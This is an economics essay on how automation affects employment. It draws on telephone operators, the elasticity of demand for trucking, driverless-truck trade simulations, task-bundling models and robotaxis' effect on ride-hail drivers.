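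Operators whose cities switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Because of the switch, about 7 in 100 of those over 25 had stopped working by then. Operators who stayed in work tended to move into lower-paying occupations. The typical pay of their occupations fell by 5 percent over the decade, while it rose by 8 percent for operators in cities without dial. A Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced operators found that in the first year the telephone company rehired 18 and other employers hired 33, although many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterwards.

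Young women who entered the labor market after the change did much better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Most of the extra office jobs were in local industries that hadn't employed such workers before. According to a Cato Institute brief on an earlier version of the study, working women aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to take lower-paying ones. The wage data are too limited to rule out a 10 percent change in either direction. Employment did fall after the switch in the cities the Depression hit hardest, so the recovery depended on other employers wanting to hire.

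In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas described the operators as a slow "drip" of workers into lower-paying jobs. That fairly describes the women who already had the job, but not the later entrants, most of whom found other work without a measurable loss of pay.

### How far the examples apply

Historians chose these examples knowing how they ended, and all of them involve technologies and products that succeeded. A product that got much cheaper but still found few buyers rarely becomes a famous case. The point at which employment starts to fall is also hard to predict. Nobody could have used the price of a Model T to work out when employment in car manufacturing would peak, which happened nearly a century after the peak in textiles.

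In nearly all of these industries, machines did only part of the work. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others vanished because customers stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a newer technology replaced the whole business, as with telegraph operators. History therefore offers plenty of evidence about workers who were given better machines, but very little about jobs that machines took over completely. The closest example of a complete takeover is the local telephone operator. After dial service arrived, operators still handled long-distance calls and inquiries, but growth in local calling no longer created work for the women who had connected those calls. A driver whose route goes fully driverless would be in a similar position.

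The historical changes were also slow. Output per hour in steel grew by about 3 percent a year between 1860 and 1900, so an industry took decades to move from the steep part of its demand curve to the flat part, and workers could retire during the shift. AI could lower costs much faster. Bessen limits his forecasts to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because demand for services such as finance and health care might be satisfied after that.

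### Where freight sits on the curve

Much of what trucks carry is food, cloth, steel and cars, or things made from them. By Bessen's late estimates, demand for cloth, steel and cars, the three goods he studied, now barely responds to price. If driverless trucks made a car 1.5 percent cheaper, as with the table in the earlier example, sales would rise by only about 0.2 percent at an elasticity of 0.15. Demand for such goods, measured in tons, has probably leveled off.

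That still leaves the distance each ton travels, the choice between truck and rail, and uses for trucking that don't exist yet. On new uses, Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch who joined Imas in the interview with Patel, offers a thought experiment. A Mongolian in the distant past might have expected that people with more machines would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people kept inventing new things to buy. Hardly anyone would have paid to have single parcels trucked to their home when haulage was expensive, and cheaper haulage could lead to other new uses.

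Uber's 2018 model is the most optimistic estimate of that potential. Trucks with human drivers run only about a third of each day. Driverless trucks could run two thirds of it or more, which would spread the cost of each truck over more miles. In one simulation, putting a million driverless trucks on long-distance routes created a need for 1.4 million additional drivers for local trips nationwide, according to the Econlib article. The result depends on how much more freight shippers would send at lower prices, and Uber had a commercial interest in it.

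Even if driverless trucks saved the drivers' entire 44 percent share of the cost, freight would move only a short way along its demand curve compared with cotton cloth, whose price fell by more than 99 percent over two centuries. Bessen expects elasticities to change slowly when a new technology serves the same markets as the old one. How shippers respond to prices today is therefore a better guide to the next decade of trucking than the history of cotton.

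## How much more driving is wanted when driving gets cheaper

If the country needs a fixed amount of hauling, a fall in trucking costs should not change freight traffic. Economists measure that traffic in ton-miles (one ton of freight moved one mile) or truck-miles (one truck driven one mile, full or empty). A truck that takes 20 tons on a 100-mile trip produces 2,000 ton-miles and 100 truck-miles. Sending the same goods in two half-empty trucks doubles the truck-miles without changing the ton-miles. Drivers' work depends mainly on truck-miles, but much of the research measures ton-miles, and some of it measures how traffic responds to the price of diesel rather than the price of haulage.

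### Shoppers and shippers

Cheaper haulage can add traffic because shoppers buy more goods or because shippers move the same goods differently. The earlier table example, which gave haulage an elasticity of 0.1, covered only the response of shoppers. Haulage was 5 percent of the table's price, and drivers accounted for 44 percent of the haulage cost. Even if driverless trucks saved that entire 44 percent and added no other costs, a $500 table would be only $11 cheaper.

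Haulage is a larger part of the price of heavy, cheap goods. If it made up half the price of a load of gravel, the same saving would cut the price by 22 percent. But a builder buys gravel to make something like a driveway, and gravel is only part of what the driveway costs.

Shippers have more ways to respond. They can buy from a cheaper supplier farther away, order smaller amounts more often, close a regional warehouse or stop using the railroad. The formula for firms that choose between workers and other inputs works here too. If t is haulage's share of a good's cost, the elasticity of demand for haulage is

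(t × ε) + ((1 − t) × σ)

where ε is the elasticity of demand for the good, and σ is how far firms shift toward haulage when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the alternatives. When t is 5 percent, an ε of two adds 0.1 to the total, while a σ of just 0.3 adds almost 0.3. The small share of transport in prices is therefore a good reason to expect little extra freight from shoppers, but it doesn't limit what shippers might do.

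### Diesel prices and truck traffic

Nobody has yet observed a large fall in freight rates caused by driverless trucks, so researchers have looked at how truck traffic responds to the price of fuel. When the US government set its first fuel-efficiency standards for heavy trucks in 2011, it needed to know whether trucks that burned less diesel would travel more. Economists call this extra driving the rebound effect, and the Jevons paradox is its extreme case.

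In *Fuel price elasticities for single-unit truck operations in the United States*, Winebrake, Green and colleagues (2015) studied trucks that carry their load on the same frame as the cab, such as garbage trucks and local delivery trucks. Three of the researchers worked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also paid for part of the study. They compared yearly changes in truck-miles from 1980 to 2012 with changes in the diesel price, allowing for economic growth, road building and housing construction. Each 1 percent rise in the diesel price went with 0.03 or 0.04 percent more truck-miles, depending on the model, and neither figure was statistically different from zero. A 1 percent rise in homes under construction went with about 0.17 percent more truck-miles. In a companion study of combination trucks, the tractors with trailers that do most long-distance haulage, the same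 group found fuel-price elasticities of essentially zero.

Those results don't prove that demand is fixed, because diesel is only part of the cost of running a truck, about a fifth in 2025. At that share, a 10 percent fall in the diesel price cuts the cost of haulage by 2 percent. If haulage had an elasticity of 0.4, truck-miles would then rise by only 0.8 percent. An effect that small is hard to detect in about 30 yearly changes, especially since officials changed how they counted truck-miles in the middle of the period and the recorded total jumped by 36 percent in one year. The researchers dropped that year from their analysis.

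Within the margin of error, truck-miles could rise by up to about 0.08 percent when diesel gets 1 percent cheaper. With fuel at a fifth of costs, that implies an elasticity for haulage of up to 0.4, or up to 0.2 if fuel made up two fifths. The drivers' break-even elasticity of 2.3 is far higher. With fuel at a fifth of costs, it would have changed truck-miles by almost 0.5 percent for each 1 percent change in the diesel price, which the researchers would almost certainly have detected.

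Two things weaken the inference. Carriers may absorb changes in fuel costs to keep their customers, as Winebrake and colleagues point out, in which case shippers never face a different price. In Portugal, according to research they cite, freight traffic fell when the cost of moving a ton of freight rose, but increased with the price of oil, which suggests that fuel prices can be a poor substitute for freight rates. The estimates also cover changes from one year to the next, which gives a company little time to find new suppliers or close a warehouse.

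Estimates based on ton-miles or on freight rates are higher. West and colleagues estimated in 2011 that ton-miles rise by 0.05 percent when fuel gets 1 percent cheaper, which implies an elasticity for haulage of about 0.25 if fuel is a fifth of costs. Winebrake and colleagues put little trust in this figure because the official count of ton-miles leaves out many household, retail and government shipments. In 2014 Guerrero used published estimates of how freight responds to its own price to calculate a rebound effect of 31 to 36 percent. If the rebound came only from lower haulage costs, the elasticity would be between 0.8 and 1.8, depending on fuel's share of costs. But Guerrero's source estimates come largely from research from the 1970s and 1980s and from a simulation of Belgium's transport network.

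### A simulation of driverless freight

In *What Will Autonomous Trucking Do to U.S. Trade Flows?*, Huang and Kockelman (2019) modeled trade between 3,109 American counties to predict what shippers would do with more time to adjust. The model starts with the $1.04 trillion of goods that the United States exported in 2015 and traces the materials and parts needed to make them back through each layer of suppliers. At every step, the buyer chooses a county to buy from, then truck or rail, and then, if the goods go by truck, a driverless or human-driven one. Lower trucking costs can therefore change where goods come from as well as how they travel.

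Huang and Kockelman report that a 25 percent cut in costs per ton-mile would raise truck ton-miles by 11 percent, reduce rail ton-miles by 4.8 percent, and raise total ton-miles by 3.1 percent. Dividing 11 by 25 gives a trucking elasticity of about 0.4.

Their detailed results don't quite match that summary. They list the 11 percent increase for a scenario where driverless trucks cost half as much to run as human-driven ones, and a slightly smaller increase for the 25 percent cut.

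| Cost of driverless trucks compared with human-driven ones | Truck ton-miles | Rail ton-miles | Total ton-miles | Truck increase divided by cost cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent lower | +9.4% | −7.0% | +1.3% | 0.38 |
| 50 percent lower | +10.8% | −4.8% | +3.1% | 0.22 |
| 75 percent lower | +18.8% | −6.3% | +6.5% | 0.25 |

For a 25 percent cut, 0.4 is a fair figure on either version. For deeper cuts, it is too high.

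Much of the extra truck traffic would come from the railroads. In the scenario where driverless trucks halve the cost, trucks gain about 45 billion ton-miles and trains lose about 19 billion, or 43 percent of the trucks' gain. With a 25 percent cost cut, rail's loss is about 70 percent of the gain. The rest of the gain comes from buyers who choose suppliers farther away. A driver earns the same from a load that used to go by train as from a new one, so the whole increase counts for drivers. But railroad workers lose the freight that moves to trucks, and trucks can take each load from the railroads only once. Driverless trucks carry most of the truck freight that goes more than 500 miles, while human drivers keep most of the freight that goes less than about 250 miles.

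The model may understate the response. It holds exports fixed, so foreign buyers don't buy more when goods get cheaper. It also leaves the cost of human-driven trucks unchanged, so the average cost of trucking falls by less than the headline cut. And in the model, almost all truck freight for one large group of manufactured goods shifts to rail when trucks get cheaper, which makes little economic sense. Without that group, truck ton-miles would rise by 15 percent rather than 11.

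Another assumption in the model has the opposite effect. It assumes that some shippers will prefer driverless trucks for reasons unrelated to cost or speed, so offering them draws freight to the road even at the same price. That may be why doubling the cost cut from 25 to 50 percent adds so little traffic. Huang and Kockelman also expect most of these trucks to carry an attendant who can sleep or do office work on the way, so their simulation is better evidence about cheaper trucks than about trucks with no one aboard.

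Other work suggests that most freight would not switch between truck and rail after a moderate change in price. *Pricing Freight Transport to Account for External Costs* (2015), by David Austin of the Congressional Budget Office, examined the effect of charging truck and rail freight for the accidents, road damage, congestion and pollution it causes. Those costs are about eight times higher per ton-mile for trucks than for trains, but Austin estimates that charging for them would have moved only 3.6 percent of ton-miles from truck to rail.

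A more recent model, in Noguchi's *Evaluating Autonomous Truck Adoption* (2026), allows for a larger response. In it, driverless trucks could increase freight by more than 25 percent on some routes, but only under the assumption that shippers send much more freight when trucking gets cheaper, which isn't evidence that they would.

### Smaller loads and new roads

Ton-miles can miss some of the extra driving. Suppose a shop sells 1,200 boxes of tiles a year. Each delivery costs $150, however many boxes are on the truck, and keeping a box in stock for a year costs $4. The cheapest plan is to order 300 boxes at a time, four times a year. If a delivery costs $96 instead, the cheapest plan is to order 240 boxes at a time, five times a year. The price of a delivery has fallen by 36 percent and the number of deliveries has risen by 25 percent, though the shop sells no more tiles.

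In the standard inventory formula behind this example, the elasticity of deliveries is always 0.5, assuming a small delivery costs as much as a large one. A steel mill that already fills every truck might not change anything, and a supplier that combines several shops' orders on one truck would need fewer extra trips. Still, smaller and more frequent loads could add truck-miles that a model of ton-miles would leave out.

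Road building provides a different kind of evidence that the amount of driving is not fixed. When a city adds highway lanes, driving takes less time. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured traffic in 228 American metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003. Officials may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, which would make the effect of roads on traffic look larger than it is. To avoid this problem, the two economists predicted each area's highways from the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the railroads of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate system, assuming that these old routes influenced where highways went but did not otherwise affect modern traffic.

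Duranton and Turner found that 10 percent more interstate lanes led to about 10 percent more interstate traffic. Truck traffic responded even more, rising by 10 to 20 percent, and their preferred estimate was 23 percent. Trucks made up 13 percent of interstate traffic in an average area in 2003 but between 19 and 29 percent of the extra traffic. In an earlier version of the paper, they described a city's demand for driving as "very elastic" and attributed part of the growth to businesses that rely heavily on transport.

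This shows that the amount of trucking in a city isn't fixed, but it doesn't show that the whole country's freight would grow as much. If a trucking company goes through Nashville instead of Memphis because of a new highway, Nashville gains truck traffic and the country gains almost none. Duranton and Turner suggest that long-haul truckers may use improved routes much more. A company might also move its warehouse to the better-connected city. Because nobody measured how much the extra lanes reduced the cost of a truck trip, the results can't be turned into a price elasticity.

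Local jobs grew much less than truck traffic. In an online appendix, Duranton and Turner estimate that 10 percent more interstate lanes raised employment in trucking and warehousing by 1.3 to 2.8 percent. When they compared each area only with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. This fits the explanation that many of the extra trucks were passing through, driven by people who worked for companies elsewhere.

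### Passenger travel

Personal travel seems to increase much more than freight when somebody else does the driving. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) imitated life with a self-driving car by giving 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Thirty-four households had the chauffeur for one week and nine for two. The chauffeur could take people wherever they wanted, or go out alone to run errands and pick up friends. The researchers tracked each household's travel during the chauffeur period and in the weeks before and after it.

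The households' car mileage rose by 60 percent. Over half of the extra miles were driven with only the chauffeur in the car, on trips such as errands or drives home to avoid paying for parking. Mileage rose by 121 percent for households with retired people and by 137 percent for the households that had driven least before the experiment. Trips by public transit fell by 70 percent, so cars took passengers from buses and trains much as cheaper trucks would take freight from rail.

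An earlier pilot in the San Francisco Bay Area found a larger increase, 83 percent, but had only 13 participants. Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles*, describe a retired woman who expected to be a poor subject because she rarely left her neighborhood, but who more than tripled her car travel. At first she attributed this to the novelty of having a chauffeur, but she also took longer trips that she had long wanted to make and hadn't felt able to drive herself. Those trips are latent demand, which would remain after the novelty wore off.

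The size of the increase is still uncertain. The chauffeur was free, and a week is too short for anyone to settle into new habits. But some people in the pilot felt guilty about sending a person out with their dirty laundry, which they wouldn't feel about sending a car. The results also don't give a price elasticity, because the chauffeur saved households the time and effort of driving while they still paid for fuel.

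Passengers differ from freight because automation can spare them the effort of driving. An older person may stay home mainly to avoid driving at night, so a robotaxi can change the decision to go out. A furniture company already hires someone else to drive, so automation would change only the size of its bill, which is a small part of the price of a table. Even a large rise in demand for robotaxis would therefore be weak evidence about demand for trucking.

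### Comparing demand with the break-even elasticity

Demand for freight rises as its price falls, except perhaps within a single year, when the elasticity may be near zero. Over a decade or so, Huang and Kockelman's results imply an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on which cost cut is matched to the 11 percent increase and whether the odd group of manufactured goods is included. Extra demand from shoppers might add another 0.1, and smaller, more frequent loads could raise truck-miles further. A reasonable long-run range for the elasticity of truck-miles is 0.2 to 1, and about 0.5 fits the evidence best, though Guerrero's older sources could support a figure as high as 1.8.

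The table shows what each elasticity would mean for drivers if their productivity rose by 10 percent, assuming that drivers account for 44 percent of haulage costs and carriers pass on all the savings.

| Elasticity of demand for haulage | Extra freight | Change in drivers' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed quantity) | 0% | −10% |
| 0.2 | +0.9% | −9.1% |
| 0.5 | +2.2% | −7.8% |
| 1 | +4.4% | −5.6% |
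| 1.8 | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| 2.3 (break-even) | +10% | 0% |

Cheaper trucking therefore increases the amount of freight hauled, but assuming a fixed amount still gives close to the right number of lost jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra freight saves about a fifth of the jobs that would be lost if the amount were fixed, and even at the highest estimate it doesn't save all of them. These figures assume that every extra load needs a driver, which isn't true of freight carried by driverless trucks.

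## Why extra demand helps workers only while a person is needed

An extra load carried by a driverless truck creates no work for a driver. The same is true of any job that a machine can do from start to finish. Even if customers buy twice as much, sellers will meet the new demand with more machines.

The employment formula needs one more term to cover this case. Let m be the share of output that machines produce without anyone from the occupation. Employment is then

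L = (1 − m) × D(p)/A

where D(p) is still the quantity customers buy and A is output per worker. To keep every worker, total sales have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − m). Suppose a city's taxi drivers provide 100,000 rides a day, and then robotaxis arrive.

| Share of rides without a driver | Daily rides needed to keep every driver in work |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| 25% | 133,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |
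| 90% | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Elastic demand can make up for a partial takeover. If robotaxis took a quarter of all rides and ridership rose by half, human drivers would have 12.5 percent more rides. But robotaxi companies can keep adding cars. If lower robotaxi fares brought in the new riders, human drivers would also have to match those fares to win any of them.

Extra demand still creates work for people when machines can do only part of what the customer buys. A load that crosses the country without a driver may still need a driver at each end, which is why Uber's 2018 model projected so many new local jobs.

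### Five tasks in ten hours

Most professional jobs combine several tasks, and AI now does some of them well. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models what happens to the person who does the remaining tasks. The term "O-ring" comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used it in 1993 to describe production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product, as when a lawyer drafts an excellent will but forgets to have it witnessed.

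In the model, a job's output is the quality of each of its n tasks multiplied together:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The worker has h hours to divide among the tasks. The quality of a task is the worker's skill, a, multiplied by the time the worker spends on it.

Suppose a worker with a skill of 1 splits a ten-hour day evenly among five tasks. Two hours on each task produce a quality of 2, so output, the product of the five qualities, is 2⁵, or 32. An even split is best because moving an hour from one task to another would reduce the product of their qualities from 2 × 2 to 1 × 3.

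Now a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 2, exactly as well as the worker did. The worker has 2.5 hours for each of the other four tasks, and output rises to 2 × 2.5⁴, or about 78. If the qualities added up instead of multiplying, output would rise only from 10 to 12. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. The machine doesn't even need to be as good as the worker. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output rises as long as

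θ > (a × h/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

If a machine takes over one of five tasks, it raises output when its quality is above 2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.82. A machine less than half as good as the worker can therefore raise output.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. If machines of quality 2 took over four of the five tasks, the job would be 80 percent exposed, yet the worker's output would rise from 32 to 160.

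The size of the gain depends on generous assumptions. Someone who spends 25 percent longer preparing for a client meeting probably doesn't prepare 25 percent better. If quality rose with the square root of time, automating one task would raise output to 50 rather than 78. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, stress that workers also have to spend time instructing AI and reviewing what it produces. Even if quality rose in proportion to time, one hour of this work would limit output to about 51. Two hours would eliminate the gain, since the worker could have done the task in that time.

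Someone also has to buy the extra output. If customers want only as much as before, a firm that employed 100 of these workers now needs 41.

### The last task

If machines of quality 2 take over more tasks, output rises to 148 with two tasks automated and 200 with three, then falls to 160 with four. With four automated, the worker spends all ten hours on the remaining task and does it at quality 10. Giving that task to a machine of quality 2 would cut output to 32, so partial automation has made the worker harder to replace. But once machines do all five tasks, output no longer depends on the worker.

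Automating the last task that needs a person also saves the whole salary. Imas and a co-author imagine that automating any single task costs a firm $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that need a person, the firm spends the money and still has to employ someone. If the task is the only one left, the firm can stop paying everyone who holds the job. With 100 workers earning $100,000 each, it would recover the $10 million in a year.

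That contrast is overstated for many large employers, which can cut staff long before every task is automated. If 20 clerks each lose a twentieth of their work, the firm can manage with 19. The argument works best where the employer needs a whole person however little work is left. For example, a truck that drives itself for 90 percent of a trip but needs someone in the cab for the rest saves the employer almost none of the driver's wage.

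Job losses could therefore come suddenly. Suppose machines can do all five tasks equally well and keep improving, and the firm always uses the best mix of worker and machines.

| Quality of the machines | Output with the worker | Output of the machines alone | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 32 | 168 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| 6 | 12,960 | 7,776 | 5,184 |
| 8 | 40,960 | 32,768 | 8,192 |
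| 9 | 65,610 | 59,049 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Until the machines reach quality 8, every improvement makes the worker more valuable. By quality 10, the best a person can do by spending a whole day on one task, the worker adds nothing. The table leaves out the cost of the machines and the price cuts that would follow such a rise in output. It also assumes the machines keep improving at the last task. If they stayed at quality 2 on that task while improving at the other four, the worker's contribution would keep growing.

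A reader commenting on Imas's essay similarly concluded that a firm might wait until others had automated 19 of a job's 20 tasks and then eliminate the job overnight. Gans and Goldfarb also expect adoption to come in jumps. Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if the technology improves smoothly.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans agrees that the remaining work can expand to fill the day, but warns that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. The worker may be worth more to the firm than before, but the firm can also turn to full automation if the worker asks for a raise.

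### Weak and strong bundles

The O-ring model takes the list of tasks in a job as given, but employers can also split a job, giving some tasks to a machine and the rest to fewer people. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that the effect of AI depends on how much a firm loses by splitting the job. In a weak bundle, the firm can separate the tasks with little loss, while in a strong bundle one person has to do them together, and AI can help that person but not replace them.

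For example, a lawyer might spend 30 hours a week drafting and 10 advising clients. If the tasks separate cleanly, AI can do the drafting and each lawyer can advise four times as many clients, so the firm needs that many more clients to keep all its lawyers. If the lawyer has to work through each draft to give good advice, AI might save only 10 of the 40 hours, and a third more clients would be enough. Garicano and colleagues find that AI takes work away from people in weak bundles, where tasks separate easily, once demand for the product is inelastic enough.

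Luis Garicano uses travel agents as his example of a weak bundle in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Customers could search for flights and book hotels online without losing much, and travel agent employment is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com-era peak. The agents who stayed moved into planning expensive and complicated trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, though part of that rise could come from the lowest-paid agents losing their jobs, which raises the average.

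He contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94 percent probability that computers would automate the work of accountants and auditors. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow 5 percent through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls 6 percent. An accountant applies tax law to a particular client and signs an audit that banks and regulators rely on, while a clerk mostly records transactions and reconciles ledgers.

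Garicano names three things that hold a bundle together:

- **Unpredictable requests.** A routine customer service call can turn into a difficult one halfway through. Managers at a Chinese customer service firm that had used AI for two years told one of his co-authors that constant switching between the AI and a person would cost too much.
- **Tasks that improve each other.** A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
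- **Shared responsibility.** If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, clients and courts need to know whom to blame.

All three could weaken. Switching between AI and a person is less of a problem if AI can handle more of the difficult calls, and Garicano accepts that courts and regulators could in principle learn to hold AI systems accountable. Responsibility also protects fewer people than it seems to, because a firm needs one partner to sign an audit but doesn't need a team of juniors to prepare it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that protecting the bundle of tasks in a senior job can eliminate the less expert job that used to supply the automated task.

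Freelance work offers some early evidence, because clients can buy a single task as easily as a whole project. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Content writing is common on ChatGPT and easy to separate from other work, and postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Postings for video and animation, which people less often attempt with ChatGPT, gained about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

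Projects that involved AI included slightly more tasks than other projects and combined them in less familiar ways. Their advertised budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. This is consistent with people keeping the broader jobs, but clients may not pay the advertised amount, and those who want AI skills may have had more ambitious projects to begin with. The researchers also work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers complement each other.

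### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

The tasks the machine takes over also affect who can do the remaining work. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed in the same decades.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
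| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining problem-solving needed more expertise, so fewer people qualified and pay rose. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder parts, such as tracking stock and working out prices. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which far more people could do, so employment grew and pay fell.

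*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) finds the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large change, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall.

Demand could explain part of the contrast between the two occupations. Autor and Thompson's model assumes a demand elasticity above one, but they acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because employers already had as much bookkeeping as they wanted. Online shopping also created many warehouse jobs, which probably helps explain the growth in inventory clerks. The pay figures are harder to explain through demand alone, since lower demand for accounting clerks should have pushed their wages down.

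Taxi driving followed the same pattern as inventory clerking, with the number of drivers rising while pay stagnated. The software that made the job easier to enter still required a human driver, but robotaxis don't.

### Robotaxis and ride-hail drivers

Robotaxis are the best current test of what happens when a machine does a whole job and demand is elastic. The chauffeur experiments in California suggested that people would travel much more if they didn't have to drive. If extra demand alone protected workers, ride-hail drivers should be doing well in cities with robotaxis.

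*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, had commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026, after opening in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, its busiest month in the state so far. If a driver completes 20 rides a day, that is a day's work for about 2,500 drivers. Not all of that work was taken from drivers, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home.

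Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. With human drivers, those miles would have been working time, but in driverless cars they add to the total amount of driving without adding any jobs. The empty miles also raise the cost of each ride, which limits how far fares can fall.

Ride counts don't show whether lower fares attracted the passengers. In June 2026 Waymo began inviting frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to pay $29.99 a month for priority matching, free cancellations and 10 percent back in credits (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). If Waymo can sell priority, it probably has more riders than cars at busy times. Much of its growth may therefore come from more cars, new cities and passengers who like having no driver, rather than from low fares. If so, fares could fall once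 Waymo has more cars, and demand has not yet fully responded to lower fares.

The evidence points to losses for drivers. In Los Angeles, ride-hail drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to figures from the data firm Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). In Atlanta, a union of Uber and Lyft drivers says Waymo is lowering their pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026).

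Neither report proves that robotaxis caused the decline. The union has an interest in the issue, and a comparison of Los Angeles before and after Waymo could also reflect other changes in the number of drivers, what Uber and Lyft pay, or how much people go out. A comparison with similar cities that have no robotaxis would be more convincing. Still, both reports match what the formula predicts when m rises faster than total ridership, and neither gives any sign that drivers have shared in the growth.

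Automated work can also come to need a person again. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A passenger in a hurry to cross Los Angeles now has a good reason to choose a human driver, so while the pause lasts, growth in demand for those longer trips will create work for people.

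### How far office work still needs people

Office jobs are safer than driving jobs only as long as AI can't do all the tasks involved, and that may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to measure how close AI is to doing the work of Epoch's staff. The tests use tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the points on average.

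Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models in November, including those two newer ones, and none met the employee standard. Yet those two models lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. One reason for such a gap, according to Hong and colleagues, is that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

If the quality of a job's tasks multiplies, as in the O-ring model, an average score of 65 percent falls far short of a whole employee's output. Five tasks each done at 65 percent of the standard would produce 0.65⁵, or 12 percent, of that output. Raising each task to 82 percent, an increase of about a quarter, would roughly triple the total to 37 percent. Points on a grading sheet aren't the same as quality in the model, but the example shows how a moderate rise in scores can be a large step toward replacing someone.

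Someone also has to judge what the models produce. If a model can't do that reliably, a firm that lets it choose between drafts may end up with the wrong one. A worker who can tell good research from bad would then be like the person who spends all ten hours on the last task.

The tests probably understate how much paid work AI could take over. Epoch holds its staff to a demanding standard, and many buyers would accept a weaker report if it cost a few dollars and arrived in ten minutes. Employers can also use AI for the tasks it does well and keep fewer people for the rest. The separate, well-defined assignments that firms already send to contractors are probably the easiest to hand over to AI, so contractors may lose work well before employees do.

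However, Epoch is a single small research organization, and its results provide little evidence about jobs that depend on meeting clients, negotiating or taking legal responsibility. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They point to chess and Go, where teams of people and computers briefly beat the best of either alone, until computers improved so much that a human partner no longer helped.

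## Which truck-driving jobs driverless trucks could replace

Driverless trucks are best suited to long highway trips, which most truck drivers don't make. Imas and the co-author write that roughly 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and news reports have often treated a total of that size as the number of jobs at risk. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, argue that such reports misread federal job statistics, overlook the work drivers do besides driving, and miss that local trips, which provide most of the jobs, will be much harder to automate than long ones.

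### How many drivers make long trips

The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups drivers of heavy trucks and tractor-trailers with light-truck drivers, who mostly deliver packages and other small loads, and driver/sales workers, who sell goods or take orders along a route. Together they number about 3 million, including both people who deliver flowers in vans and people who haul full trailers from Chicago to Dallas.

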